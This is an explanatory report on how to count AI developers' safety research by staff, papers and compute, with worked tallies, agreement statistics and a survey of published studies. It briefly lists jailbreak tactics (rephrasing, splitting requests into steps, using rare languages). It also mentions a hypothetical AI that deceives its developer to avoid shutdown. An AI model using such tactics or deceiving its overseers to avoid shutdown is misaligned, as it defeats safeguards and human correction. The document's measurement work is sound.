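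A simple way to identify the harm a project addresses is to complete the sentence "If this project succeeds, fewer people will suffer from…". "Invented drug doses" is specific enough to sort, but "untrustworthy AI" is too vague. Research that only measures a harm is harder to judge, because a study of job losses doesn't prevent them. But Bengio and colleagues suggest that monitoring can help workers and policymakers prepare, so it seems reasonable to count such a study if the developer publishes it. A study that only helps the sales department find customers doesn't count.

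Many projects fit two sections. The simplest rule is to assign each project to the section that fits it best, and to divide it between sections only if it clearly serves several purposes.

Doubt about how to classify a project affects the total only when it is unclear whether the project falls within the Report's scope, not merely which category it belongs to. Work on users' emotional dependence on chatbots can raise either kind of doubt. The 2026 edition covers dependence under human autonomy, a systemic risk, but its section on manipulation also mentions products that foster dependence because their developers designed them to keep users engaged. The work counts whichever section the coder chooses. The 2025 edition has no section on dependence, so the coder has to decide whether to count the work at all.

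### A developer with 1,000 research staff

Suppose a developer has 1,000 research staff, 150 of whom work on the twelve projects below. The last four columns show how many of those 150 count under the 2025 edition, the 2026 edition, the EU Code's four specified risks, and a very narrow definition that includes only biological and chemical misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control.

| Project | Category | People | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | EU Code | Narrowest |
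| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Malicious use | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cyber misuse | Malicious use | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fraud and sexual-image abuse | Malicious use | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence operations | Malicious use | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Factual reliability | Malfunctions | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | Malfunctions | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
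| Loss of control | Malfunctions | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Privacy | Systemic risks | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labour-market research | Systemic risks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Users' emotional dependence | Systemic risks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Copyright | Systemic risks | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy use | Systemic risks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 150 | 144 | 114 | 60 | 52 |
| Share of research staff | | 15.0% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% |

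In the EU column, influence operations count as a form of harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. This classification assumes that the eight people work on large campaigns rather than single fake reviews.

The 2025 total consists of 50 people working on malicious use, 64 on malfunctions and 30 on systemic risks. The 2026 total consists of 50 on malicious use, 54 on malfunctions and 10 on systemic risks.

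The table puts privacy under systemic risks, as the Report's 2025 edition does. If the coder followed the Report's definitions instead, and seven of the 12 privacy staff worked on accidental leaks (malfunctions) and five on deliberate snooping (malicious use), the 2025 figures would be 55, 71 and 18, with the total still 144.

For the same staff and the same work, the developer could correctly report a share from 5.2% to 14.4%, depending on its definition of safety. A company that wants to look generous would quote 14.4%, and a critic who thinks it neglects catastrophes would quote 5.2%. They might then argue about the company's honesty when they only disagree about which harms to count.

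Changing only the edition reduces the count by 21%, from 144 to 114. The new edition excludes the 36 people working on bias, privacy, copyright and energy use, and includes the six working on emotional dependence. It also makes the developer seem more concerned with deliberate misuse, because the share of safety staff working on malicious use rises from 35% to 44%.

### Work that the Report has no section for

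A single line for "other" would hide what the 36 people who drop out in 2026 work on. The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, has a finer list that can be used to sort their work. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks and sorts most of them into seven domains with 24 subdomains.

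The researchers started from a published list of risks from language models and tried to fit the risks they had collected into its categories. When some did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again. The risks that most often did not fit were failures of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and problems of competition and governance, so the researchers expanded the categories to include these.

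The repository has a place for each of the five projects that one edition of the Report or the other leaves out:

| Project | Edition without a section | Nearest subdomain in the repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 2026 | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Privacy | 2026 | Compromise of privacy |
| Copyright | 2026 | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Energy use | 2026 | Environmental harm |
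| Users' emotional dependence | 2025 | Overreliance and unsafe use |

Copyright work fits the subdomain only loosely. The subdomain covers AI that reproduces creative work and so reduces demand for human artists and writers, while a project to keep unlicensed books out of training data protects authors' legal rights.

With these labels, the developer can describe the remaining work without adding it to the Report's total. It could say that 114 people work on risks the 2026 Report covers, and that another 10 work on discrimination, 12 on privacy, 8 on copyright and 6 on environmental harm. Readers who prefer a broader definition can add any of these groups to the 114.

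Replacing the Report's categories with the repository's throughout would be a mistake, because the repository's are broader in some places. The repository puts cyberattacks and weapons in one subdomain, whereas the Report has a section for each. The invented developer's 12 people on biological and chemical misuse and 10 on cyber misuse would be counted as a single group of 22.

The name of the seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", can also be misleading. Of the twelve projects, loss of control clearly belongs there, and factual reliability might. Someone who counted only this domain as safety work would get 30 people, or 54 with factual reliability included, and would leave out everyone working on weapons. The "safe" heading in NIST's framework can mislead in the same way.

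Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. This can help a coder choose between malicious use and malfunction, since harm that a human causes intentionally is usually malicious use. But "intentional" means that the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and an AI system can pursue goals too. Harm from a system that deceives its developer to avoid shutdown would therefore count as intentional, although the Report puts loss of control under malfunctions.

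The repository has some weaknesses as a standard for sorting. One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. At an earlier stage, two of them independently judged which of 23 articles to consider and agreed on 21, but deciding whether to consider an article is easier than choosing among 24 subdomains.

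The repository also changes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reported over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks in December 2025, and the repository now has over 1,700 from 74. A count that uses its subdomains should include the version, just as it includes the edition of the Report.

### Checking the result with a second coder

One person's decisions may depend on habits or opinions that nobody else shares. Having a second person sort some of the same projects is a cheap way to find out. The simplest measure is the percentage of projects on which the two agree, but two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

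kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders each look at 20 projects and decide whether each one is safety work. The table shows two possible results.

| | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
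| Both include the project | 8 | 1 |
| Both exclude it | 8 | 15 |
| Only the first coder includes it | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second coder includes it | 2 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the balanced sample, each coder includes 10 of the 20 projects. If they had chosen at random at that rate, both would include a given project 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would exclude it another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

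In the lopsided sample, each coder includes three of the 20 projects. Two people who each included 15% of projects at random would both include a project 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both exclude it 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so chance agreement is 74.5%. The coders still agree on 16 of 20 projects, but kappa is only (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

The lopsided sample is closer to a real developer's research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Two coders can agree on hundreds of projects to make a model faster and still disagree on most of the projects that might count as safety work. In the lopsided sample, at least one coder included each of five projects, but both included only one of them. It is better to draw the sample mainly from projects that at least one person might plausibly call safety work.

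There is a good case for publishing both percentage agreement and kappa. *Assessing human–nature connection*, a study in which two assessors tested a tool for rating wetlands, reports both because critics say that percentages overstate agreement and that kappa understates it.

Kappa values are more useful than the labels researchers attach to them, because the labels differ between scales. A kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" on the scale in *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, but weak on the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a statistical review. The fracture study concedes that the scale's bands are arbitrary. In a sample of 20, a single decision can also change kappa noticeably. If the second coder in the balanced sample had excluded one of the eight projects that both included, kappa would have fallen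 from 0.60 to 0.50.

Kappa also assumes that the coders decide independently, so the second coder should not see the first one's answers. It assumes that the categories don't overlap, but the Report's do. For the test, each coder should therefore choose one main category for each project, even if the final count divides some projects among several.

It also helps to calculate agreement separately for whether a project counts and for which category it belongs to. The headline figure depends only on which projects count, so disagreement about categories affects just the breakdown. When the coders find a pattern in their disagreements, they can rewrite the rule and try it on new projects, since recoding the sample they discussed would mostly test whether they remember the discussion.

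### A team that serves several purposes

The twelve projects above each have one main purpose, but some safety work is more general. Suppose 16 more of the developer's 1,000 research staff work on resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that users sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request, breaking it into smaller steps, or asking in a language that is rare in the training data. This can work for questions about nerve agents, malicious code, fraud or propaganda. The team's work therefore applies to all four malicious-use areas, and this example assumes it applies to them equally.

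Full counting adds all 16 members of the team to each of the four areas it serves, for a total of 64. Fractional counting divides the team equally among the areas, adding four people to each, so the total stays at 16.

The narrowest definition covers only two of the four areas: biological and chemical misuse, and cyber misuse. With fractional counting, eight of the 16 fall under it. The EU Code also covers influence operations, so 12 fall under the Code.

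| Definition | Without the team | Fractional counting | Full counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 Report | 144 | 160 | 208 |
| 2026 Report | 114 | 130 | 178 |
| EU Code's four risks | 60 | 72 | 108 |
| Narrowest | 52 | 60 | 84 |

Full counting gives a 2026 total of 178, although only 130 people do the work. The developer could raise the total further without hiring anyone by listing more purposes for the same team.

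But full counting is the right method for some questions. If a regulator asks how many people work at least partly on cyber misuse, the answer is 26, because it includes the 10 specialists and all 16 people on the jailbreak team. The error is adding that number to the totals for the other areas, because those totals include the same 16 people.

The total under full counting also depends on how finely the categories divide the work. All four areas belong to malicious use, so a tally by the three main categories counts the team once and gives 66 people for malicious use. A tally by section gives 114 for the same people. A reader who sees "full counting" in the notes still has to check whether the writer counted by main category or by section.

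Fractional counting has a weakness too. If the developer stopped caring about fraud and propaganda, it might still need all 16 people to protect against weapons and cyberattacks, since the same tricks work on all of these. By that measure, the narrowest count should include the whole team and come to 68. The fractional figure of 60 instead measures how the developer's effort divides among purposes, which is usually the relevant measure for a share of research staff.

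The equal division is also an assumption. If half of the team's test questions concern biological and chemical weapons and the rest cover the other three areas equally, eight people count toward the weapons area and about 2.7 toward each of the others. The number of people inside the narrowest definition then rises from 8 to about 10.7. Records of what the team tests are better evidence for the division than the team's description of its aims. Without records, equal shares are a reasonable choice if the assumption is stated alongside the count.

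### Hard cases

Reliability is probably the easiest category to inflate, because the Report defines it as doing what the developer or user intends, which fits almost any improvement to a product. For example, Anthropic's engineering group builds the infrastructure and systems that make its model Claude "reliable and trustworthy", but few people would call engineers who maintain servers safety researchers.

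A stricter rule would count a reliability project only if it aims at errors that could hurt someone and measures whether those errors become rarer. Suppose six of the invented developer's 24 reliability staff work on medical and legal errors, while 18 try to raise scores on general-knowledge questions. Under the stricter rule, the 2026 count falls from 114 to 96. The 18 may well prevent some harm, since a model that knows more facts makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but the developer would want their work done anyway to sell its product.

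Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define which uses of computing power make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies describe their activities differently to avoid a limit, and that lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. They would rather class some harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. That makes sense for a limit, where one loophole can defeat the purpose. A count doesn't need to err in one direction, so it can include both a strict figure and a generous one, such as 96 and 114.

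Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, raises a different difficulty because its benefits are so general. Anthropic describes its interpretability team's work as "a foundation for AI safety". Bengio and colleagues mention such research as one way to detect a misaligned model, which supports putting it under loss of control. But they also say the lack of good explanations makes it harder to ensure reliability and to decide who is liable for harm. The repository has a subdomain for a lack of transparency or interpretability, but this category doesn't identify the resulting harm.

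If the invented developer also had 20 interpretability researchers, counting them all under loss of control would raise the narrowest count from 52 to 72. Splitting them equally between loss of control and reliability would raise it to 62. A project with a clear target, such as finding signs of deception inside a model, should be counted under the category that target belongs to. More basic research is best listed on a separate line, so that readers can see how much the total depends on it.

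Companies moderate content with classifiers, which are programs that check questions and answers for forbidden content, and with people who review what the classifiers flag. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might disclose its use of computing power, with 4% going to safeguard classifiers and another 4% to research that does not advance capabilities. Adding the two together would double the apparent share of research, though running a classifier isn't research.

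Staff counts have the same problem. If the invented developer employed 100 reviewers outside its research department and added them to the 114, it would count 214 safety staff. Dividing 214 by the 1,000 research staff gives 21.4%, but that denominator leaves out the reviewers. Including them gives 214 out of 1,100, or 19.5%, which is valid but is no longer a share of research staff.

Moderators also handle very different kinds of content. A filter for questions about pathogens belongs under biological and chemical risks, and one for fake investment offers belongs under criminal activity. The Report has no section for a swearing filter, though the repository lists profanity under exposure to toxic content. Someone who can't get a breakdown of the moderation team should leave it out of the main total and report its size separately.

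Child safety is defined by who is harmed, whereas the Report groups harms by cause. Blocking sexual images of children belongs under AI-generated content and criminal activity. So does removing such images from training data. In 2023, researchers found hundreds of them in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image models. A project to stop pupils from making fake nude pictures of their classmates belongs in the same place, even though the offenders are children.

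Other child-safety work belongs elsewhere. A project to stop teenagers from becoming dependent on a chatbot fits under human autonomy in the 2026 edition. A project to keep violent stories away from eight-year-olds has no section in that edition, and the closest match is again the repository's subdomain on toxic content. A developer that puts its whole child-safety team under malicious use will overstate that category and may also count work outside the edition's scope. Many readers want to know how much a company does to protect children, so the count can include a note with the team's full size alongside the breakdown by category.

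### Signs of a bad tally

A large "other" group often means that the categories do not suit the work or that the coders gave up too early. If the invented developer counted the 36 people who work on bias, privacy, copyright and energy use as "other", that group would contain 24% of the 150 people. Readers could not tell whether the group consisted of privacy researchers or of product teams that someone wanted to call safety staff.

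"Other" is sometimes the accurate label, however. When Slattery and colleagues coded risks by cause, they labeled 21% of them "Other", either because the original source did not make clear whether a human or an AI system was responsible or because both were. They defined the label and explained why they had used it. A reader who is given no such explanation has reason to ask for the list of projects.

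Category totals that add up to more than the number of safety staff are a sign of full counting. This is harmless if the writer discloses it and does not use the sum as a headcount. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, for example, disclose that they gave some papers several risk labels. A table with only percentages can hide full counting, because the writer may have divided each category by the inflated sum so that the shares add up to 100%. In the invented developer's 2026 count, malicious use makes up 64% of the total with full counting (114 of 178) but 51% with fractional counting (66 of 130).

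Readers should also be suspicious of a figure that jumps in the year of a new edition, or one that stays steady. Suppose the invented developer keeps its jailbreak team the same size but hires 30 more people to work on loss of control between the two editions. It would report 144 safety staff in both years if it used the 2025 list for the first year and the 2026 list for the second. Counting both years with each list shows the increase of 30, from 144 to 174 on the 2025 list and from 114 to 144 on the 2026 list.

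## What counts of published research have found

Published counts of AI safety papers range from 80 to about 45,000. Most of that spread comes from differences in the definition used, the papers searched and the years covered. Few of these counts were meant to measure one developer's effort.

### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. It also had to concern "safe AI development", meaning technical research towards systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. The researchers sorted the papers by hand, mostly from titles and abstracts, and checked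 their choices with a language model. They found 80 papers, in nine approaches:

| Approach | Aim | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when answers are hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
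| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts by AI to gain power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make models worse at dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deception to test remedies on | 1 |

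Two more approaches had no papers: the safety of interactions between AI systems, and the control of systems that may be misaligned.

This is a narrow definition based on catastrophic risk. It leaves out work on models already in use and methods of protecting a model from theft, which can count under California's SB 53. But it includes commercially useful work. The largest group covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. Delaney and colleagues say the main benefit of such techniques to companies is a more helpful product. Excluding the whole group would reduce the count to 49, but that would be too strict because the group also includes methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

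Human feedback makes up 39% of the 80 safety papers, not 39% of all the companies' research, for which the study has no total.

### Safety and reliability papers, 2020 to 2025

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, do report a total to compare safety papers against. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (the three above, Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as "safety and reliability" research, meaning work that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models safer or more reliable.

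To find them, they first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "trust" and "testing". OpenAI models then rejected most of the matches and put each remaining paper in one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation, including ordinary performance tests;
- alignment before deployment, including work to make models helpful;
- risks and traits after deployment, such as addictiveness and persuasiveness;
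- ethics and bias;
- the safety of AI agents;
- interpretability and transparency;
- policy and governance;
- privacy and security.

The definition is wider than the harm-inclusive boundary, because a performance test can count even if it has little to do with preventing harm.

Safety papers make up about 17% of the companies' generative AI research (255 of 1,527 papers) and 12% of the universities' (438 of 3,578). An appendix lists 1,272 and 3,140 papers under "all generative AI", but that row appears to leave out the safety papers. Adding them back gives 1,527 and 3,578, the totals the paper reports elsewhere for all generative AI research. Dividing by the appendix figures instead gives shares that are too high, 20% and 14%. A footnote in the paper gives the shares as 16% and 12%.

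These totals are smaller than those in the abstract because the appendix counts papers fractionally by author. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper, and the other half isn't counted if the remaining authors work at institutions outside the study. This weighting reduces the number of safety papers from 1,178 to 693 and the total number of papers from 9,439 to 5,105. Without it, safety makes up 15% of the companies' papers.

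Strauss and colleagues' main finding is that companies increasingly publish on alignment and pre-release testing, and pay less attention to how their products behave in use. Even among papers on testing, they estimate that only 15–35% deal substantively with deployed systems. They also searched all the papers for high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, which came up in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. After weighting, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53.

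This is fairly good evidence that companies publish little about products in use, but the percentages are rough. The search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about doctors and patients. The eight categories also make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Each paper could have only one label, and several papers on sycophancy were counted under alignment even though the definition of the post-deployment category includes sycophancy.

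### Judging research by its title

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, compares companies by what they put on their websites. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Google model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company.

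The share of published research devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The author calls Anthropic's decline "very robust" and suggests that people who judged only by current output might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI.

Titles are weak evidence of whether a paper is safety research. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, sounds like it is about improving summaries, but Delaney and colleagues treat that kind of training as safety research. Rounding also discards information. If the model rates a title 45% safety, 40% capabilities and 15% other, the paper counts as "not safety", even though safety is the most likely category. The post doesn't define safety, so whether a paper on bias counts depends on what the model treats as safety.

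Anthropic's decline has other possible explanations. The author mentions that the product side of the company may simply have become more vocal. Another is that Anthropic puts many alignment posts only on a separate blog, which the analysis seems to have missed. The author also warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with the other two, because adding a paper to an index is not the same as featuring it on the company's blog.

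### Safety papers at three conferences

Another recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers a field instead of a few companies. It classifies all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML (2019–2026) and NeurIPS (2019–2025). A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, which covers frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety, so most work on bias and factual errors is excluded. This definition is close to one limited to catastrophic risks, but it selects papers by topic and sets no minimum size of harm.

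| Year | Safety papers | Accepted papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The total for 2026 is 999 safety papers. The post also gives a figure of 954, which is the number of those papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve when they looked for the organisations behind them. They found a safety organisation or funder from their list behind 150 of the 954, or 16%, compared with five of nine in 2019. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the established safety organisations, and it is weak evidence about whether frontier developers are doing more.

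The ranking of organisations, which covers all the years together, depends on how a paper gets credited:

| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers with any affiliated author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, a research training programme | 48 | Not stated |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | 46 | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 74 |
| Anthropic | Not stated | 51 |

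Google DeepMind ranks third by papers led, but first among the companies when any author's affiliation counts, with more than twice as many papers. The rule for papers led favours organisations that are not companies, because Mila could get credit for papers its members only co-wrote or mentored, while a company had to lead the paper. Counting any affiliation favours companies instead, since a single Google DeepMind author on a university project adds a whole paper to the company's count.

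### The same papers under two definitions

*Whose Safety?*, the November 2026 study of how research addresses anti-Blackness, gives the clearest measurement of how a narrow or broad definition of safety changes the count. DeepSeek models classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics as safety, ethics, reliability or other, based on their titles and abstracts. Because safety and ethics are separate classes, a reader can compare a narrow count with a broader one while keeping everything else the same.

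| | 2020 | 2025 | 2020–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 69,290 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 2,182 (3.1%) |
| Safety and ethics | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) | 6,408 (9.2%) |
| Broader count ÷ narrower count | 10.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Adding ethics research to the count of safety research multiplied it by ten in 2020 but only doubled it in 2025, because narrow safety research had grown much faster than ethics research. A narrow figure therefore can't be converted into a broad one with a fixed factor. The choice of definition also changes the apparent growth, since safety's share rose about 13-fold while the combined share rose less than two and a half times.

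The combined figure only approximates a count that uses the harm-inclusive boundary. The ethics class includes philosophical work that may not aim to prevent harm, and the separate reliability class includes some work that does. Work on the same subject can also fall into different classes. For example, methods of training a model without exposing personal data count as ethics, but attacks that extract such data from a language model count as safety.

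Some of the topics people most associate with catastrophe are rare even under the narrow definition. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk account for 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72%. A large count under a definition based on catastrophic risk can therefore consist mostly of general methods that are only indirectly connected to any particular catastrophe.

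### Broader and looser counts

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses keywords to count "responsible AI" papers at six conferences. It finds 1,521 papers in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024. The topics resemble the full list in a trustworthy-AI framework: security and safety (641 papers), fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). These add up to 1,756, more than the number of papers, because a paper can fall under several topics.

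At the four general conferences in the group, responsible AI made up about 8% of papers in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. Readers could take this as evidence that interest in safety has stalled, or take the 25-fold rise in the three-conference count as evidence that it has grown. The two figures are compatible if narrow safety work grew while the share of papers on other responsible-AI topics fell. Keyword searches can also miss new research that uses new terms.

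The broader framework has 641 papers under its "security and safety" heading, fewer than the 744 safety papers that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds for the same year at only three conferences. Part of the reason may be that much interpretability research fits better under the framework's heading for transparency and explainability.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, reports by far the largest count in *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO found them with a machine-learning model it trained on a "very broad definition". ETO's *How we define AI safety* requires that the research focus on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects, which includes a good deal of ordinary reliability engineering. ETO warns that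 the model produces some false positives and that its totals are estimates.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* took a different approach and followed citations. It began with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude keep those it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000. It is useful for finding papers, but the author acknowledges that it is skewed towards the starting set. If few of the first 350 papers dealt with bias in AI systems, few papers on that subject would have cited three of them.

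### Comparing the counts

| Count | Papers searched | Who or what classified them | Result | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaney and colleagues | Three companies, 2022 to July 2024 | People, with a model as a check | 80, no share | Catastrophic-risk |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Keywords, then models | 1,178 of 9,439 (12%) | Harm-inclusive, plus reliability |
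| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | 378 posts and papers from three companies, 2016–2025 | A model reading titles | Trends for each company | Undefined |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | A model reading abstracts | 2,328 of 55,794 (4.2%) | Close to catastrophic-risk |
| *Whose Safety?* | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Models reading abstracts | 2,182 of 69,290 (3.1%), or 6,408 (9.2%) with ethics | Close to catastrophic-risk, or broader with ethics |
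| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a model | 6,442 of 102,329 (6.3%) | Safety and ethics together |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2025 | Keywords | 1,521, about 8% at general conferences | A whole trustworthy-AI list |
| ETO | Articles with English abstracts, 2018–2023 | A trained model | About 45,000 | Very broad |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Papers linked by citations, since 2020 | A model | Nearly 4,000, no share | Undefined |

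The share of papers that count as safety or ethics work depends on which papers a study collects. Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 such papers, 6.3% of their collection, while *Whose Safety?* found 6,408, or 9.2%. Roytburg and Miller's collection is much larger. It includes workshop papers but lacks the 2025 proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS, where safety was growing quickly. The choice of conferences also affects broad counts more than narrow ones. Leaving out the three ethics conferences in *Whose Safety?* would have removed 31% of its ethics papers for 2025 but only 2% of its safety papers.

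Delaney and colleagues' search covered papers only up to July 2024. In the three-conference count, the yearly number of safety papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, so a new search of the same companies under the same definition might well find many more than 80. An average over several years can hide such a change. The 4.2% share for 2019–2026, for example, is half the share for 2026 alone.

The count depends heavily on how central safety has to be to a paper. In *Whose Safety?*, a first pass kept 3,172 safety papers, and a second pass removed nearly a third of them, mostly because safety was only a side issue. A model from another company matched 98% of the first-pass decisions about whether to keep a paper (kappa 0.89) and 85% of the decisions about whether the paper's concern was central enough, where kappa was only 0.46.

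Two of the narrow counts agree closely. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* puts safety at 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1% of papers in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and *Whose Safety?* puts it at 1.5%, 4.0% and 6.4%. Both use DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, so they could share the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the counts are accurate.

### What papers leave out

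Companies don't publish all their safety research. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons: a paper may help attackers, competitors or foreign governments, and writing one takes time. They think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, since describing how a model resists attacks can help someone plan a new one. The ten robustness papers they found may therefore understate companies' robustness work more than the 19 interpretability papers understate their interpretability work.

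Secrecy about other research has the opposite effect, raising safety's share of a developer's papers. Suppose a developer finishes 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and 24 of the other 90. Safety makes up 25% of its papers but 10% of its projects. If the developer then kept more of its capabilities work secret from competitors, safety's share of its papers would rise without any more safety research. This is a realistic concern, since Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite a report that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons.

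Paper counts also give a short workshop paper the same weight as a major result. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a LessWrong post about the 80-paper study, calls counting papers "crude" for this reason. Weighting by citations helps only a little, because citations measure attention and a few papers dominate them. In Strauss and colleagues' data, OpenAI has 17,709 citations in total, but this omits about 13,000 citations to one of its papers. Including them would raise the total by 73%.

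The largest omission from these counts is probably the work of protecting products in use. Engineers who run filters, investigators who trace fraud and staff who suspend abusive accounts may prevent a lot of harm without writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. They also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies report safety tests of a new model, so a team that spends months testing a model before release may add nothing to the count. Measuring that work requires figures on staff or computing power.

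## Staff, compute and scorecards

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety research had used about 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Park (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean programmers, that until then outsiders could not check what share of resources frontier companies put into safety research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta appear not to have published a comparable figure since.

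### What the 6% covers

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can compare a company's records of computing jobs with the chips it runs.

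Anthropic calls the 6% conservative. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company left out work that advances both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. The amount of mixed work left out could be large. For example, if 6% of research compute went to pure safety research and another 15% to mixed work, counting half of the mixed work as safety would raise the share to 13.5%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 21%. Training on human feedback, the largest group in Delaney and colleagues' count of papers, might well be mixed work.

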